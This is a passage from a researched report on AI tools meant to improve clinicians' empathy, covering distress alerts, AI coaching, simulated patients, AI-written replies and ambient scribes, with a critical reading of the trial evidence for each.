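There is little other evidence on speech. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, found no studies that compared voice-based chatbots with clinicians on empathy. HAILEY's results apply more directly to patient portals, where clinicians write their replies and have time to edit them.

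### How often would a distress alert be right?

An alert also has to be right often enough to justify the interruption. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that software divides a visit into 20 segments and that in one of them the patient is distressed and the clinician misses it. The software has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, which means that it flags one in ten of the other segments by mistake:

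true alerts = 0.80 × 1 = 0.8

false alerts = 0.10 × 19 = 1.9

precision = 0.8 / (0.8 + 1.9) = 0.30

Over ten such visits, the clinician would see about 27 alerts, eight of them correct. If the errors are independent of each other, about 86% of visits would contain at least one false alert. This example assumes that every visit contains a missed moment. If only half of the visits had one, precision would fall to about 17%.

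Developers can change the balance by moving the threshold for raising an alert. Here are three invented settings for the same visit:

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | True alerts per visit | False alerts per visit | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 25% | 0.95 | 4.75 | 17% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.90 | 30% |
| High | 50% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 57% |

To reach 80% precision while keeping the medium setting's recall, the software would need a false alarm rate of about 1%. Tests on real patients' voices give little reason to expect a rate that low soon.

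Whether a precision of 30% is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let B be the benefit of catching a moment that the clinician would have missed, C the cost of a needless alert, and p the probability that the patient really is distressed. An alert is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (B + C). If catching the distress is worth four times as much as a false alert costs, the software should raise an alert whenever p is above 0.20. One can defend a ratio like that, because the usual result of a false alert is that a doctor asks a calm patient whether anything is worrying them. Few patients would mind.

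But C varies. The first needless alert of the day takes only a glance, but after the tenth the clinician may stop looking at alerts and miss the correct ones too. C is also higher during a difficult explanation than during small talk. A fixed threshold doesn't account for either change.

### Over-reliance and silence

A clinician who trusts the alerts too much may stop looking for distress. Suppose that a doctor notices half of patients' distressed moments unaided and that the software detects 40% of them, independently of the doctor. If the doctor keeps looking just as hard, they notice 70% between them:

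1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.70

If the doctor leaves the task to the software, the figure falls to 40%, which is worse than having no software. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how a system can make care worse even if all its alerts are correct.

Sharma and colleagues found little sign of over-reliance on HAILEY. Only 2.6% of the participants they classified asked for its help with every post and always used its suggestions, while 22.4% never consulted it. This last group wrote the least empathic replies, averaging 1.13, and the researchers suggest that consulting HAILEY could have helped them. They may also have been less motivated from the start, since the control group averaged 1.48 without any AI. More importantly, participants did not write more replies without HAILEY afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether they had learned to write empathically by themselves, although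 about 70% said they felt more confident.

Keeping the system silent most of the time can reduce both distraction and over-reliance. HAILEY offered suggestions only when someone clicked, and one of the supporters in Singapore asked for prompts on demand. This works for clinicians who know they are stuck, but those who haven't noticed the patient's distress are unlikely to ask for help. A system could instead interrupt only for signals it detects with high confidence and save weaker ones for a report after the visit. Faucett and colleagues propose starting with such reports, because clinicians often don't realise that they talk too much until they see the figures. Live feedback could then focus on the one or two habits that a clinician has decided to change.

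Developers also need to keep the system from interrupting a patient's silences. In the Miami clinic that Chida describes, the patient told the supervisor about her sister only after a pause. If the screen had suggested a sentence during that pause, he might have spoken first, and even kind words could have stopped her from telling him.

### Systems that adapt to the clinician's own emotion

Some researchers monitor the clinician's emotions instead of the patient's, on the theory that a confused or stressed user needs a different explanation from a calm one. *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* (Zhang, Bae and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains an AI's predictions of cannabis intoxication. It estimates the user's mood from their face and typed words, then adjusts its tone and level of detail. When the user seems stressed, for example, it explains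 the prediction step by step and in a more supportive tone.

Thirty-three people, only four of them clinicians, tried the adaptive version and a basic one, with no patients present. They rated the adaptive version higher for trustworthiness (7.85 against 5.91 out of 10) and for clarity (8.09 against 6.39). But the adaptive version also used a language model with extra training on supportive conversations, so the higher ratings may have little to do with reading the user's mood. Average stress fell by almost the same amount with both versions, 0.84 points and 0.76.

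Some of the adaptive system's replies were so supportive that they did not answer the clinical question directly. That would be a serious fault during a visit, when a doctor has only a moment to read. Higher trust can also encourage over-reliance if the system is no more accurate than before.

A coaching tool could use the same method to hold back prompts when the clinician seems overloaded. That would reduce distraction, but clinicians are probably under the most strain when they give bad news or face a very upset patient. The tool would then withhold prompts in many of the conversations where a patient's distress matters most.

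## Does AI coaching change how clinicians talk?

A report that arrives after the visit can't distract the clinician from the patient, but it's useful only if the clinician talks differently to later patients. To test this, researchers have to record the clinician again, ideally with real patients. Few have done so, and the most convincing trial dates from 2011, long before today's LLMs.

### Feedback without modern AI

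That trial tested the personalised CD-ROMs that Pollak's team had been studying. Tulsky, Arnold and colleagues (2011), in *Enhancing communication between oncologists and patients with a computer-based training program*, report on 48 oncologists in Durham and Pittsburgh and 264 patients with advanced cancer. According to The Oncology Nurse's *Oncologists Learn Empathy via Computer-Based Tutorial*, the team recorded four to eight visits for each doctor, and then all the doctors attended a one-hour lecture on communication. A random half also received the CD-ROM, which cost about $100 and took just over an hour to complete at home or in the office. It taught them how to respond to negative emotions and gave them feedback on their recorded conversations. The team then recorded all the doctors again.

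In the later visits, oncologists who had used the CD-ROM made 1.9 times as many empathic statements as those who had only attended the lecture (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Their odds of responding empathically when a patient expressed a negative emotion were 2.1 times as high (1.1 to 4.2). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a doubling of the odds is less than a doubling of the rate. Suppose that the lecture-only doctors responded empathically 22% of the time, as the oncologists in the earlier Duke recordings did:

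odds without the CD-ROM = 0.22 / 0.78 = 0.28

odds with the CD-ROM = 2.1 × 0.28 = 0.59

rate with the CD-ROM = 0.59 / (1 + 0.59) = 0.37

On that assumption, an hour of tailored feedback raised the rate from 22% to 37%, although the confidence interval for the higher figure runs from 24% to 54%. That is a large change for so little effort. Patients seem to have noticed only part of the change. They trusted clinicians in the CD-ROM group slightly more, but did not rate their communication skills significantly higher.

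A larger and more recent trial, *Patient-Clinician Communication Interventions Across Multiple Primary Care Sites* (2024), found no benefit. 

The researchers compared three approaches at 21 primary care clinics in three US health systems. Some clinics gave their clinicians in-person coaching, some gave them a coaching app, and the rest only put up examination-room posters encouraging patients to share in decisions. At the coaching clinics, an online check-in also prompted patients to tell the clinician what they most wanted to discuss. The trial covered 114 clinicians and 4,852 patients. Its main outcome was the share of patients who gave the visit the top score on CollaboRATE, a questionnaire about communication and shared decisions.

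Neither kind of coaching beat the posters. The estimates were 2.1 percentage points below the posters for the app (confidence interval from 7.3 points worse to 3.0 better) and 1.8 points below for in-person coaching (6.9 worse to 3.3 better). Patients of app-coached clinicians were also 5.6 points less likely to recommend their clinician than patients of human-coached clinicians. That difference has a p value of 0.04, but its published confidence interval includes zero, so it is weak evidence that human coaches do better.

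These results are more consistent with the CD-ROM trial than they seem. Tulsky and colleagues counted what doctors said, while the clinic trial measured how patients felt the visit had gone, and patients' ratings of communication did not clearly improve in either. The app-coached clinicians may have changed their habits in ways their patients didn't notice or value. The CD-ROM also concentrated on one habit, responding to negative emotion, and showed doctors their own lapses. Still, a hospital that buys a coaching app can't assume its patients will notice a difference.

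### AI reports on real conversations

AI could make tailored feedback much cheaper by finding the moments worth replaying. To learn what clinicians would want from such a system, Bedmutha and colleagues showed 24 of them mock-ups of a dashboard, of live alerts through a smartwatch or the room's lighting, and of replayed clips with questions from a chatbot or a person. The clinicians preferred the dashboard, especially with trends over time and details of the patients' backgrounds. Fifteen, like several of the clinicians who tried ReflectLive, thought that counts of interruptions or eye contact weren't informative enough without context. Twenty worried about finding time to use the tool.

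The team later interviewed 14 of the 15 clinicians whose visits it had used to test the software. Each commented on a personal report, which showed warmth, dominance and other social signals as line graphs. Most were interested because they had received little feedback since residency. They suggested adding clips from the recordings to remind them what was happening when a line rose or fell. One liked the idea of friendly competition with colleagues, while another thought feedback could be "scary" for clinicians who are sensitive to peer pressure. One expected to look at the reports only once or twice a month.

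These interviews tested the format of the feedback more than the AI's judgement. The example report includes sadness and irritation, which the team's models did not estimate, so at least some of its ratings probably came from human coders. The report also classes a patient's sadness and distress as "undesired". By that standard, the visit in Miami would have looked worse once the patient told the supervisor about her sister. The study ended with the interviews, so it can't show whether any of the clinicians talked differently afterwards.

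Counsellors have used automated feedback for longer. Many learn motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking. Its teachers already score sessions by counting particular behaviours. *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools* describes a program that reports six scores from a recorded session, including empathy, the percentage of questions that are open, and the ratio of reflections to questions. A reflection restates what the client has said or implied, such as "Part of you would like to stop."

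There is reasonable evidence that human scoring of real sessions can improve them. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes a German trial in which independent raters assessed trainee therapists' sessions with depressed patients, and the trainees received their scores and brief suggestions. These trainees became more competent than those without feedback, but their patients' depression did not improve more.

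The evidence for AI scoring is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 sources on AI in the training of mental health professionals. One of the better experiments randomly assigned 151 people with no training as therapists to versions of ClientBot, a chatbot that plays a client. With feedback, the share of their utterances that were reflections was 91% higher than in the comparison group (for example, 19 per 100 utterances instead of 10). After the feedback stopped, the share was still 76% higher, so the participants had learned something they could use without help, which the HAILEY trial did not show. But software counted the reflections, and people can produce a reflection without understanding the client.

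In another study, trainees who received AI feedback improved more in cognitive behavioural therapy skills than earlier groups of trainees had. However, the groups were not randomised, and an AI scored the skills. Da Silva and colleagues warn that people trained and scored by the same system may partly be learning to satisfy its criteria.

Commercial claims often rest on learners' self-reports. Lyssn, a company that sells automated feedback, reports that 100% of learners in one evaluation said their skills had increased and 96% found the feedback accurate. Imel, a professor at the University of Utah, discloses in *Using AI to Scale Quality* that he co-founded Lyssn and owns shares in it. This financial interest makes independent trials more valuable, though it doesn't mean the research is wrong.

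Larger trials are planned. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health* sets out Project AFFECT, which would test Lyssn's feedback with 50 therapists and 1,875 clients in ordinary services. It has a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually receives the tool, but at randomly assigned times. In November 2026, da Silva and colleagues still listed it as a protocol without results. Lyssn's grant record *ClientBot* describes a planned randomised trial with 200 trainee alcohol counsellors.

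NYU Langone Health's *Communication Compass* is the trial to watch for doctors. It aims to enrol 120 participants and compare personalised, algorithm-based reports for internal medicine residents with standard summary reports. The registry record gives a start date of October 2025 and a completion date of June 2027, but lists the trial as not yet recruiting, so the record may be out of date. The reports cover how residents educate and counsel patients, so even a clear success might be better evidence that they help residents explain treatments than that they help residents respond to fear.

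### Practice with an AI partner

Practice conversations are easier to study than real visits because nobody has to record a patient. The largest experiment is Lend an Ear, reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026). 968 members of the American public, not clinicians, each had three typed conversations of about four minutes with an LLM. The LLM played, for example, someone who had lost a job or whose parent had cancer.

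Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Between conversations, the control group received nothing, while a second group watched two videos by a human communication coach, totaling 92 seconds. A third group received comments on their own messages from an AI coach and could ask it questions. The fourth group had both the videos and the AI coach.

An LLM then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on three helpful behaviours and three unhelpful ones:

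score = (encouraging elaboration + validating emotions + showing understanding) − (unsolicited advice + talking about oneself + dismissing emotions)

The score can range from −12 to 12. To separate real improvement from random variation, the researchers compared each person's first score with the average of the next two and divided the change by the error expected in such a comparison. They called an improvement reliable if the result was at least 1.96.

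| Group | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| AI coach and videos | 26.3% | 0.4% |

The AI coach raised scores by an average of 0.98 standard deviations, or about 2.9 points, compared with 0.55 standard deviations for the videos. Yet nearly four in five people with the coach did not reliably improve. Some of them probably improved by less than the test could detect, because one four-minute conversation is a noisy measure of skill. The videos reduced unsolicited advice about as much as the coach did, by 0.56 standard deviations compared with 0.57, so a hospital that mainly wants its staff to stop giving advice too early could start with a minute and a half of video.

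GPT-4o played the person in trouble, coached the participants and scored the result. The coaching and the scoring also used the same six behaviours, so participants might have learned what GPT-4o scores highly rather than what comforts people.

Kumar and colleagues therefore asked 150 people to read pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard. When the conversations' scores differed by one point, readers chose the higher-scoring one 51% of the time, no better than chance. They chose it 73% of the time when the gap was five points and 93% when it was ten. So the scores reflect something people value, and the improvement is unlikely to be only a quirk of GPT-4o.

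The check provides weaker evidence for the size of the benefit. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time. But the statistical model they fitted to the readers' choices gives 51% for a one-point gap and 65% for a five-point gap, so a gap of 2.9 points would give about 58%. The readers also compared conversations from across the whole range of scores, rather than coached conversations with uncoached ones. No reader was the person in trouble, so the experiment can't show that anyone felt better understood.

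Its most useful finding for clinicians may be how inaccurately people judged themselves. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the LLM gave only 9% a comparable rating. The LLM may have been too strict, but its ratings were also almost completely unrelated to people's own. That is a good reason to give people outside feedback, and to doubt any training whose main evidence is that participants feel more skilled.

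Practice without feedback may even do harm. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with an AI patient, with or without AI feedback. Empathy fell by 0.52 standard deviations in the group without feedback, and the feedback group did better than that group by 0.72 standard deviations. This experiment, too, relied on software for scoring, and lasted a single session. Still, its results and the tiny gains in Lend an Ear's control group suggest that a hospital should not buy a simulated patient without the coaching.

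### Simulated patients for clinicians

SOPHIE, a system from the University of Rochester, combines the two. It is a talking avatar of a woman with advanced lung cancer who doesn't know that her illness is incurable. After each conversation, it gives the clinician feedback on showing empathy, being explicit and empowering the patient. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, randomly assigned 51 healthcare students and practitioners to SOPHIE or to reading material on the same skills. Everyone talked to a human actor before and after the training. The actor scored each conversation, and so did four other people who did not know which group the participant was in or whether the conversation came before or after the training. This is a much better test than having an LLM score the conversations.

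| Group | Empathy before | Empathy after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPHIE | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Reading | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The SOPHIE group's empathy score rose twice as much as the other group's, but both groups finished at 0.65. People who start with a low score have more room to improve, and an unusually low first score tends to rise on a second test anyway. Haut and colleagues checked whether the different starting points explained the gain in empowering patients and found that the gain largely held up, but they don't report this check for empathy. The reported p value for empathy, 0.002, also looks wrong, because the reported standardised difference of 0.59 between groups of 26 and 25 people gives a p value of about 0.04. SOPHIE probably helps with difficult conversations in general, but the evidence that it teaches empathy better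 than reading does is modest.

Participants rated SOPHIE's feedback 4.7 out of 5 but the realism of its avatar only 3.4, and some found the avatar "creepy". Other developers are trying to make simulated patients more realistic. *EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a second LLM that decides before each reply how strongly the patient should react and how composed they should be, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The patient can then move from shock to tears and back to practical questions.

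EmoPatient has not yet been shown to benefit trainees, because none took part in the study. One LLM played the physician, and another scored the simulated patient for shock, fear, loss of control and mixed feelings. With GPT-4o-mini as the patient, the score for loss of control rose from 2.00 to 3.52 out of 5.

These scales measure how strongly a simulated patient displays emotion, not how realistically. "Okay. What happens next in terms of treatment?" gets the lowest mark for fear, although it sounds much like what the man with the lung nodule said. Real patients mostly hint at what they feel, so clinicians who practise on simulated patients who say they are terrified may learn to respond to the distress that is easiest to notice. Wu and colleagues accept that palliative care clinicians still need to judge the simulator's realism.

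### Feedback for medical students

Medical schools already observe students with simulated patients, so they can add AI feedback without recording real patients. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro transcripts of 12 students interviewing an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The models checked which of 55 items of the patient's history, such as medications and family illness, each student had covered. Each model's ratings agreed almost perfectly with a physician's (kappa = 0.89).

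Agreement fell to 0.62 and 0.64 on 19 items about how the student explained the diagnosis and plan and counselled the patient. Those items require more judgement, and the checklist did not include empathy. The study therefore supports using LLMs to check what a student asked, but not to grade the student's empathy. A physician and three LLMs judged the models' written comments useful, but two of those LLMs had written the comments.

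AI can also help a human teacher give better feedback. In *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, Talwalkar (2026) randomly assigned 13 Yale instructors to write their comments on first-year students' interviews either unaided or with an ambient scribe. The scribe transcribed the session, including the instructor's spoken advice, and an LLM summarised that advice for the instructor to edit. The AI did not have to judge the student's manner because the instructor had already done so.

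The assisted comments scored a median of 3 out of 5 for quality, against 2 for the unaided ones, and were about seven times as long. The raters were not supposed to know which was which, but they correctly identified 58 of the 62 assisted comments and all 32 unaided ones, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores. Of the 117 statements checked from the unedited summaries, eight misrepresented what had happened and two described events that had not happened. The instructors' editing removed seven of the eight misrepresentations but neither of the invented events. Talwalkar did not test whether students who received the longer comments later interviewed patients better.

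### Do the gains reach real visits?

The trials that measured people's behaviour differ most in whom they trained and whom those people were talking to.

| Trial | Participants | Whom they talked to in the final test | Time of the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulsky and colleagues | 48 oncologists | Their own patients | Visits after the training, with no long-term follow-up |
| Haut and colleagues | 51 students and practitioners | An actor | One conversation after the training |
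| *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* | 94 novice counsellors | An AI patient | Same session |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 members of the public | An AI partner | Same session |

Only the CD-ROM trial shows that practising doctors spoke differently to their own patients, and it did not use modern AI. The AI trials show that people can learn in about an hour to give more empathic replies. But the people in those tests knew that their task was to be supportive, while a doctor in a clinic also has to notice that a patient is upset while thinking about something else, such as a scan.

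Skills from practice can carry over to the clinic, but the best examples involve far more training than SOPHIE's sessions, which took less than 30 minutes. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a systematic review, describes a 38-hour course for radiotherapy teams in Belgium. With simulated patients, staff who took the course expressed empathy about four times as often as staff on a waiting list. They also gave more support in real consultations. Software could offer many more hours of practice at little extra cost, but nobody knows yet how many busy clinicians would use them.

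Expressions of empathy may also fade sooner than other skills. In *Enduring impact of communication skills training*, Fallowfield, Jenkins and colleagues (2003) followed British oncologists after a three-day course with actors and human teachers. Three months later, doctors who had taken the course expressed empathy with their own patients 69% more often than doctors who had not. A year after that, the team recorded 74 of the trained doctors again. They still asked open questions and interrupted even less, but their expressions of empathy had fallen from an average of 3.22 to 1.49.

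Fallowfield and colleagues rewatched the videos of the doctors with the steepest falls. These doctors nodded, touched patients and let them finish talking about their feelings, so the researchers concluded that they were now showing empathy without words. The researchers came up with this explanation after the fact, and they had no comparison group because the control doctors had by then been offered the course. If the explanation is right, a coach that worked only from transcripts would have told these doctors that they were getting worse.

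## Do patients benefit when clinicians sound more empathic?

Randomised trials suggest that patients gain much less from a clinician's empathy than surveys indicate, so the British oncologists who voiced less empathy a year after their course may not have served their patients any worse.

### Trials and correlations

Some trials train one group of clinicians in empathy, leave another group alone and compare what happens to their patients. Jeremy Howick, now professor of empathic healthcare at the University of Leicester, and his colleagues found seven such trials, which *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* later re-examined. The patients had chronic pain, anxiety, distress from cancer or irritable bowel syndrome, or were visiting primary care. Those who saw trained clinicians did better by a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.18 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). The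 SMD puts results from different scales into the same unit:

SMD = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

An SMD of 0.18 means that the average patient of a trained clinician does better than about 57% of patients of untrained clinicians, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014), in *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, pooled 13 randomised trials that tried to improve the relationship in various ways and found an even smaller effect on health, 0.11.

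Results vary a lot between individual trials. *How empathic is your healthcare practitioner?* cites a trial with 180 general practitioners (GPs) and 842 patients with osteoarthritis. Training GPs in empathy reduced the pain patients reported by one point on a ten-point scale, which is comparable to the benefit of many drugs. The paper also mentions trials in which patients took their medication more reliably, but doesn't give the size of that effect.

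A larger British trial found no benefit. In *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*, Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 53 general practices either to carry on as usual or to take an online course in empathy and realistic optimism, which lasted less than an hour. Over the next six months, 806 patients with muscle or joint pain reported almost the same pain in both groups, with a difference of 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (97.5% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.31). Bishop and colleagues had set one point as the smallest difference that would matter to patients, so the trial ruled out a useful effect on pain. The course also did not make patients feel more able to cope with their symptoms, either in this group or among 876 patients who came about something else.

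The practitioners did become more confident that they could convey empathy, and remained so eight months later. But confidence is weak evidence that they spoke differently, as the Lend an Ear experiment showed. An hour of training may also be too little, since empathy courses in an earlier review averaged ten hours. This matters for AI coaching because one of its main attractions is that it takes little time.

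*The effect of practitioner empathy on patient satisfaction* (Keshtkar, Madigan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the randomised trials. Training clinicians in empathy seemed to make patients more satisfied, but the trials reported their results too poorly for the reviewers to say by how much, according to HealthDay's *Practitioner Empathy Interventions Can Improve Patient Satisfaction* (2024).

Surveys find far stronger links between empathy and patient-reported outcomes. In *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, the odds of being satisfied with a face-to-face visit were 36 times as high for patients who rated their GP in the top third for empathy as for those who rated theirs in the bottom third. Their odds of feeling able to cope were about six times as high. These figures don't show that empathy caused the differences, because the same patients rated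 both their GP's empathy and their own outcomes. A patient who is pleased with a prescription will probably give high scores for everything.

Following patients over time strengthens the evidence only slightly. In *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, Licciardone, Tran and colleagues (2024) tracked 1,470 adults with chronic low back pain for 12 months. Patients of "very empathic" physicians had less pain and better function than patients of "slightly empathic" ones, and empathy predicted good outcomes better than opioids, non-drug treatments or spinal surgery. But the patients weren't randomly assigned to doctors or treatments. People who have spinal surgery tend to be in worse condition beforehand, and people whose backs improve may come to think more highly of their doctor.

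The link between empathy and patient outcomes also depends on who rates the empathy. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' and clinicians' ratings of the clinicians' empathy had a correlation of only 0.12. Patients who rated their clinician as more empathic were less anxious afterwards and more satisfied, but the clinicians' own ratings predicted neither outcome. An AI coach adds a third rating, and raising it will help patients only if they notice a difference in the clinician. In the trials of the CD-ROM and the coaching app, patients mostly did not notice one.

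If coaching improves health, the effect will be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardized mean difference of 0.18, a trial would need about 480 patients in each group, and more if each clinician treats several of them. None of the trials of AI coaching described so far followed patients' health.

### Readers prefer the AI's replies

LLMs are good at producing empathic words. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies, most of which compared AI-written replies to patients' questions with replies by physicians or other professionals. For empathy, the pooled SMD was 1.02 in the AI's favour (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60), which means the average AI reply would score higher than about 85% of the professionals' replies. The effect in the training trials was much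 smaller, at 0.18, but those trials measured how patients fared rather than what readers thought of a text.

Only four of the ten studies reported empathy in a form that the reviewers could pool.

| Questions about | Who rated the replies | Result for empathy |
|---|---|---|
| General health (Germany) | 64 patients, and physicians | Patients' average: ChatGPT 4.18, physicians 2.70 (scale 1 to 5) |
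| Multiple sclerosis (Italy) | 1,133 people with the disease | ChatGPT 1.38 points higher (scale 10 to 50) |
| Autism (China) | Health professionals | ChatGPT higher |
| Inflammatory bowel disease (China) | Several evaluators | ChatGPT 3.98, physicians 3.95 (scale 1 to 5) |

The gap was 1.5 points out of five in Germany and almost zero in the bowel disease study, so the average is a poor predictor of what a hospital would find. The bowel disease study also included excerpts from consultations in which patient and physician had exchanged several messages, and in these the evaluators judged ChatGPT less empathic than the physicians. A coaching tool has to handle such exchanges, where the right reply depends on what the patient said earlier.

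In at least three of the four studies, the raters judged answers to other people's questions. The German patients were asked, "How empathetic or friendly is the response?", so a reply could score well just by being cheerful. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, which pooled 13 studies for an SMD of 0.87, found that 14 of the 15 studies it reviewed used unvalidated scales. The two reviews share several studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

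Some of the AI's advantage may come from length. In the best-known study, clinicians compared answers to questions from an online forum and judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words, and the physicians' averaged 52. In another study, ChatGPT wrote brief replies, and raters did not find them significantly more empathic than replies from plastic surgeons and their staff. A doctor can't easily copy the longer style in conversation, because 211 words take almost a minute and a half to read aloud.

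A high empathy rating is also weak evidence that an answer is safe. In the German study, physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, but the patients could not tell which ones and rated them highly. The physicians who wrote the competing answers made more harmful suggestions than ChatGPT did. None of the ten studies included a direct question about whether patients trusted the advice, or any follow-up to see whether they acted on it or got better.

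In the commentary *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (November 2026), Mishuris, Murray and Pandita accept that LLMs can write warmly, but object that a rating of one written answer leaves out most of what empathy involves in a clinic, such as timing and adjusting to a patient's cues. They think patients' failure to spot the harmful answers should influence hospitals' decisions more than the size of the empathy effect should. They also doubt that having a clinician check the AI's work is enough, because a clinician who lacks the time or knowledge to catch an error will approve it.

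Mishuris and colleagues would still apply a lower standard to a draft that a clinician edits than to an unsupervised chatbot. By that standard, a coaching tool is fairly safe because the doctor still gives the medical advice, but even a kind sentence can mislead a patient. If the software suggested "I'm sure it's nothing" to the doctor of the man with the lung nodule, the man might feel better and skip his second scan.

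### When people learn that AI wrote the message

Kumar and colleagues cite research in which people felt less heard when a reply was attributed to AI than when a comparable reply was attributed to a person. Four other experiments, with 556 participants, seem to contradict this. Richter and colleagues report that participants found AI-written messages of support more compassionate than those of expert human counsellors, even when they knew that AI had written them.

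Both findings can be true. Suppose the AI's better wording adds 1 point on a five-point scale and an AI label subtracts 0.4. If two messages are equally well worded, the one labelled as AI will score 0.4 lower, but a labelled AI message will still score 0.6 higher than a counsellor's weaker one. The 556 participants were also evaluating messages, not seeking comfort for their own troubles, and a person in distress may care more about who is listening.

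We can't tell from either result how a patient would react to a human doctor who had help from AI. If people feel less heard by an AI because nobody is there to understand them, a doctor prompted by AI should mostly avoid this problem, since the doctor is in the room and has chosen to respond. But patients may be comforted partly because the doctor noticed how they felt. The man with the nodule might be touched when his doctor says "You've gone quiet", but less so if he learned that the AI had suggested the words.

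The timing of the help probably matters too. A doctor who reads out a suggested sentence is close to delivering a message from an AI. But if a doctor learned to wait a few seconds longer from last month's report, few patients would think less of that habit than of one learned on a course.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether patients benefit when clinicians sound more empathic. Richter and colleagues reviewed ten studies, all using text, and none examined whether patients regard AI-assisted empathy as genuine. Their search ended in March 2025, but Mishuris and colleagues still listed the effect of disclosure on trust as unknown in November 2026. The HAILEY trial can't answer the question either, because the people who had asked for support never saw the replies.

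### Would less typing do as much?

If a hospital installs software that both writes notes and coaches doctors, and patients' ratings go up, the improvement may have come entirely from the note-writing. A doctor who doesn't have to type can look at the patient, and might notice lowered eyes without any help from emotion recognition. To find out whether the coaching helped, researchers would have to compare doctors who use both the note-writing and the coaching with doctors who use only the note-writing.

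Doctors and patients often say that AI scribes help doctors focus on the patient. Physicians interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* said they could pay closer attention to facial expressions and signs of physical distress. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 27 of 39 patients agreed that their physician had focused on them more. An Australian trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, concluded that a scribe improved patients' and clinicians' experience. But patients asked about a scribe may be inclined to praise it, and they may not remember earlier visits well enough to compare.

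Routine satisfaction surveys avoid that problem because they don't mention the scribe. *Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care* (Davis, 2026) compared patients' scores for 49 clinicians at the University of Rochester before and after the clinicians started using a scribe.

| Survey item (0 to 100) | Before | After | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the patient's questions or worries | 94.3 | 96.2 | 0.01 |
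| Overall assessment of the visit | 93.7 | 95.0 | 0.09 |
| Likelihood of recommending the clinician | 94.0 | 94.9 | 0.33 |

The item closest to empathy rose most, which is encouraging. But the study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed at Rochester during those two years could explain the rise. Scores for concern also rose by 3.2 points among clinicians who used the scribe in up to half of their visits and by only 1.8 among those who used it more, which fits badly with the idea that the scribe caused the rise. But the lighter users started with lower scores, so they had more room to improve.

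Studies comparing visits with and without an AI scribe give mixed results. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of emergency departments, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening when the clinician used AI, against 76.6% when the clinician did not. Patients whose clinician used AI were no more likely to recommend the department. *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (Patel, Stout and colleagues, 2026) analysed surveys from 8,120 patients at Emory University's clinics. Patients whose clinician used a scribe were slightly more satisfied with the time they got (odds ratio 1.13), but not with the clinician's communication or the other four items surveyed. With six comparisons, one result that weak (p = 0.033) could easily be due to chance. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*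 found no change in patient satisfaction.

A Dutch study suggests why the effect might vary. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 535 consultations with 12 GPs, before and after the GPs began using a scribe. Documentation took 43 seconds less per consultation with the scribe, but patients rated the communication about the same. Almost all the GPs said they had barely typed during consultations anyway, so the scribe could free up little of their attention. A doctor who normally types throughout the visit might gain more. One GP made less small talk because straying from the main topic made the software's summaries less accurate. Less small talk might give patients fewer chances to mention relevant family history, such as a sister's cancer.

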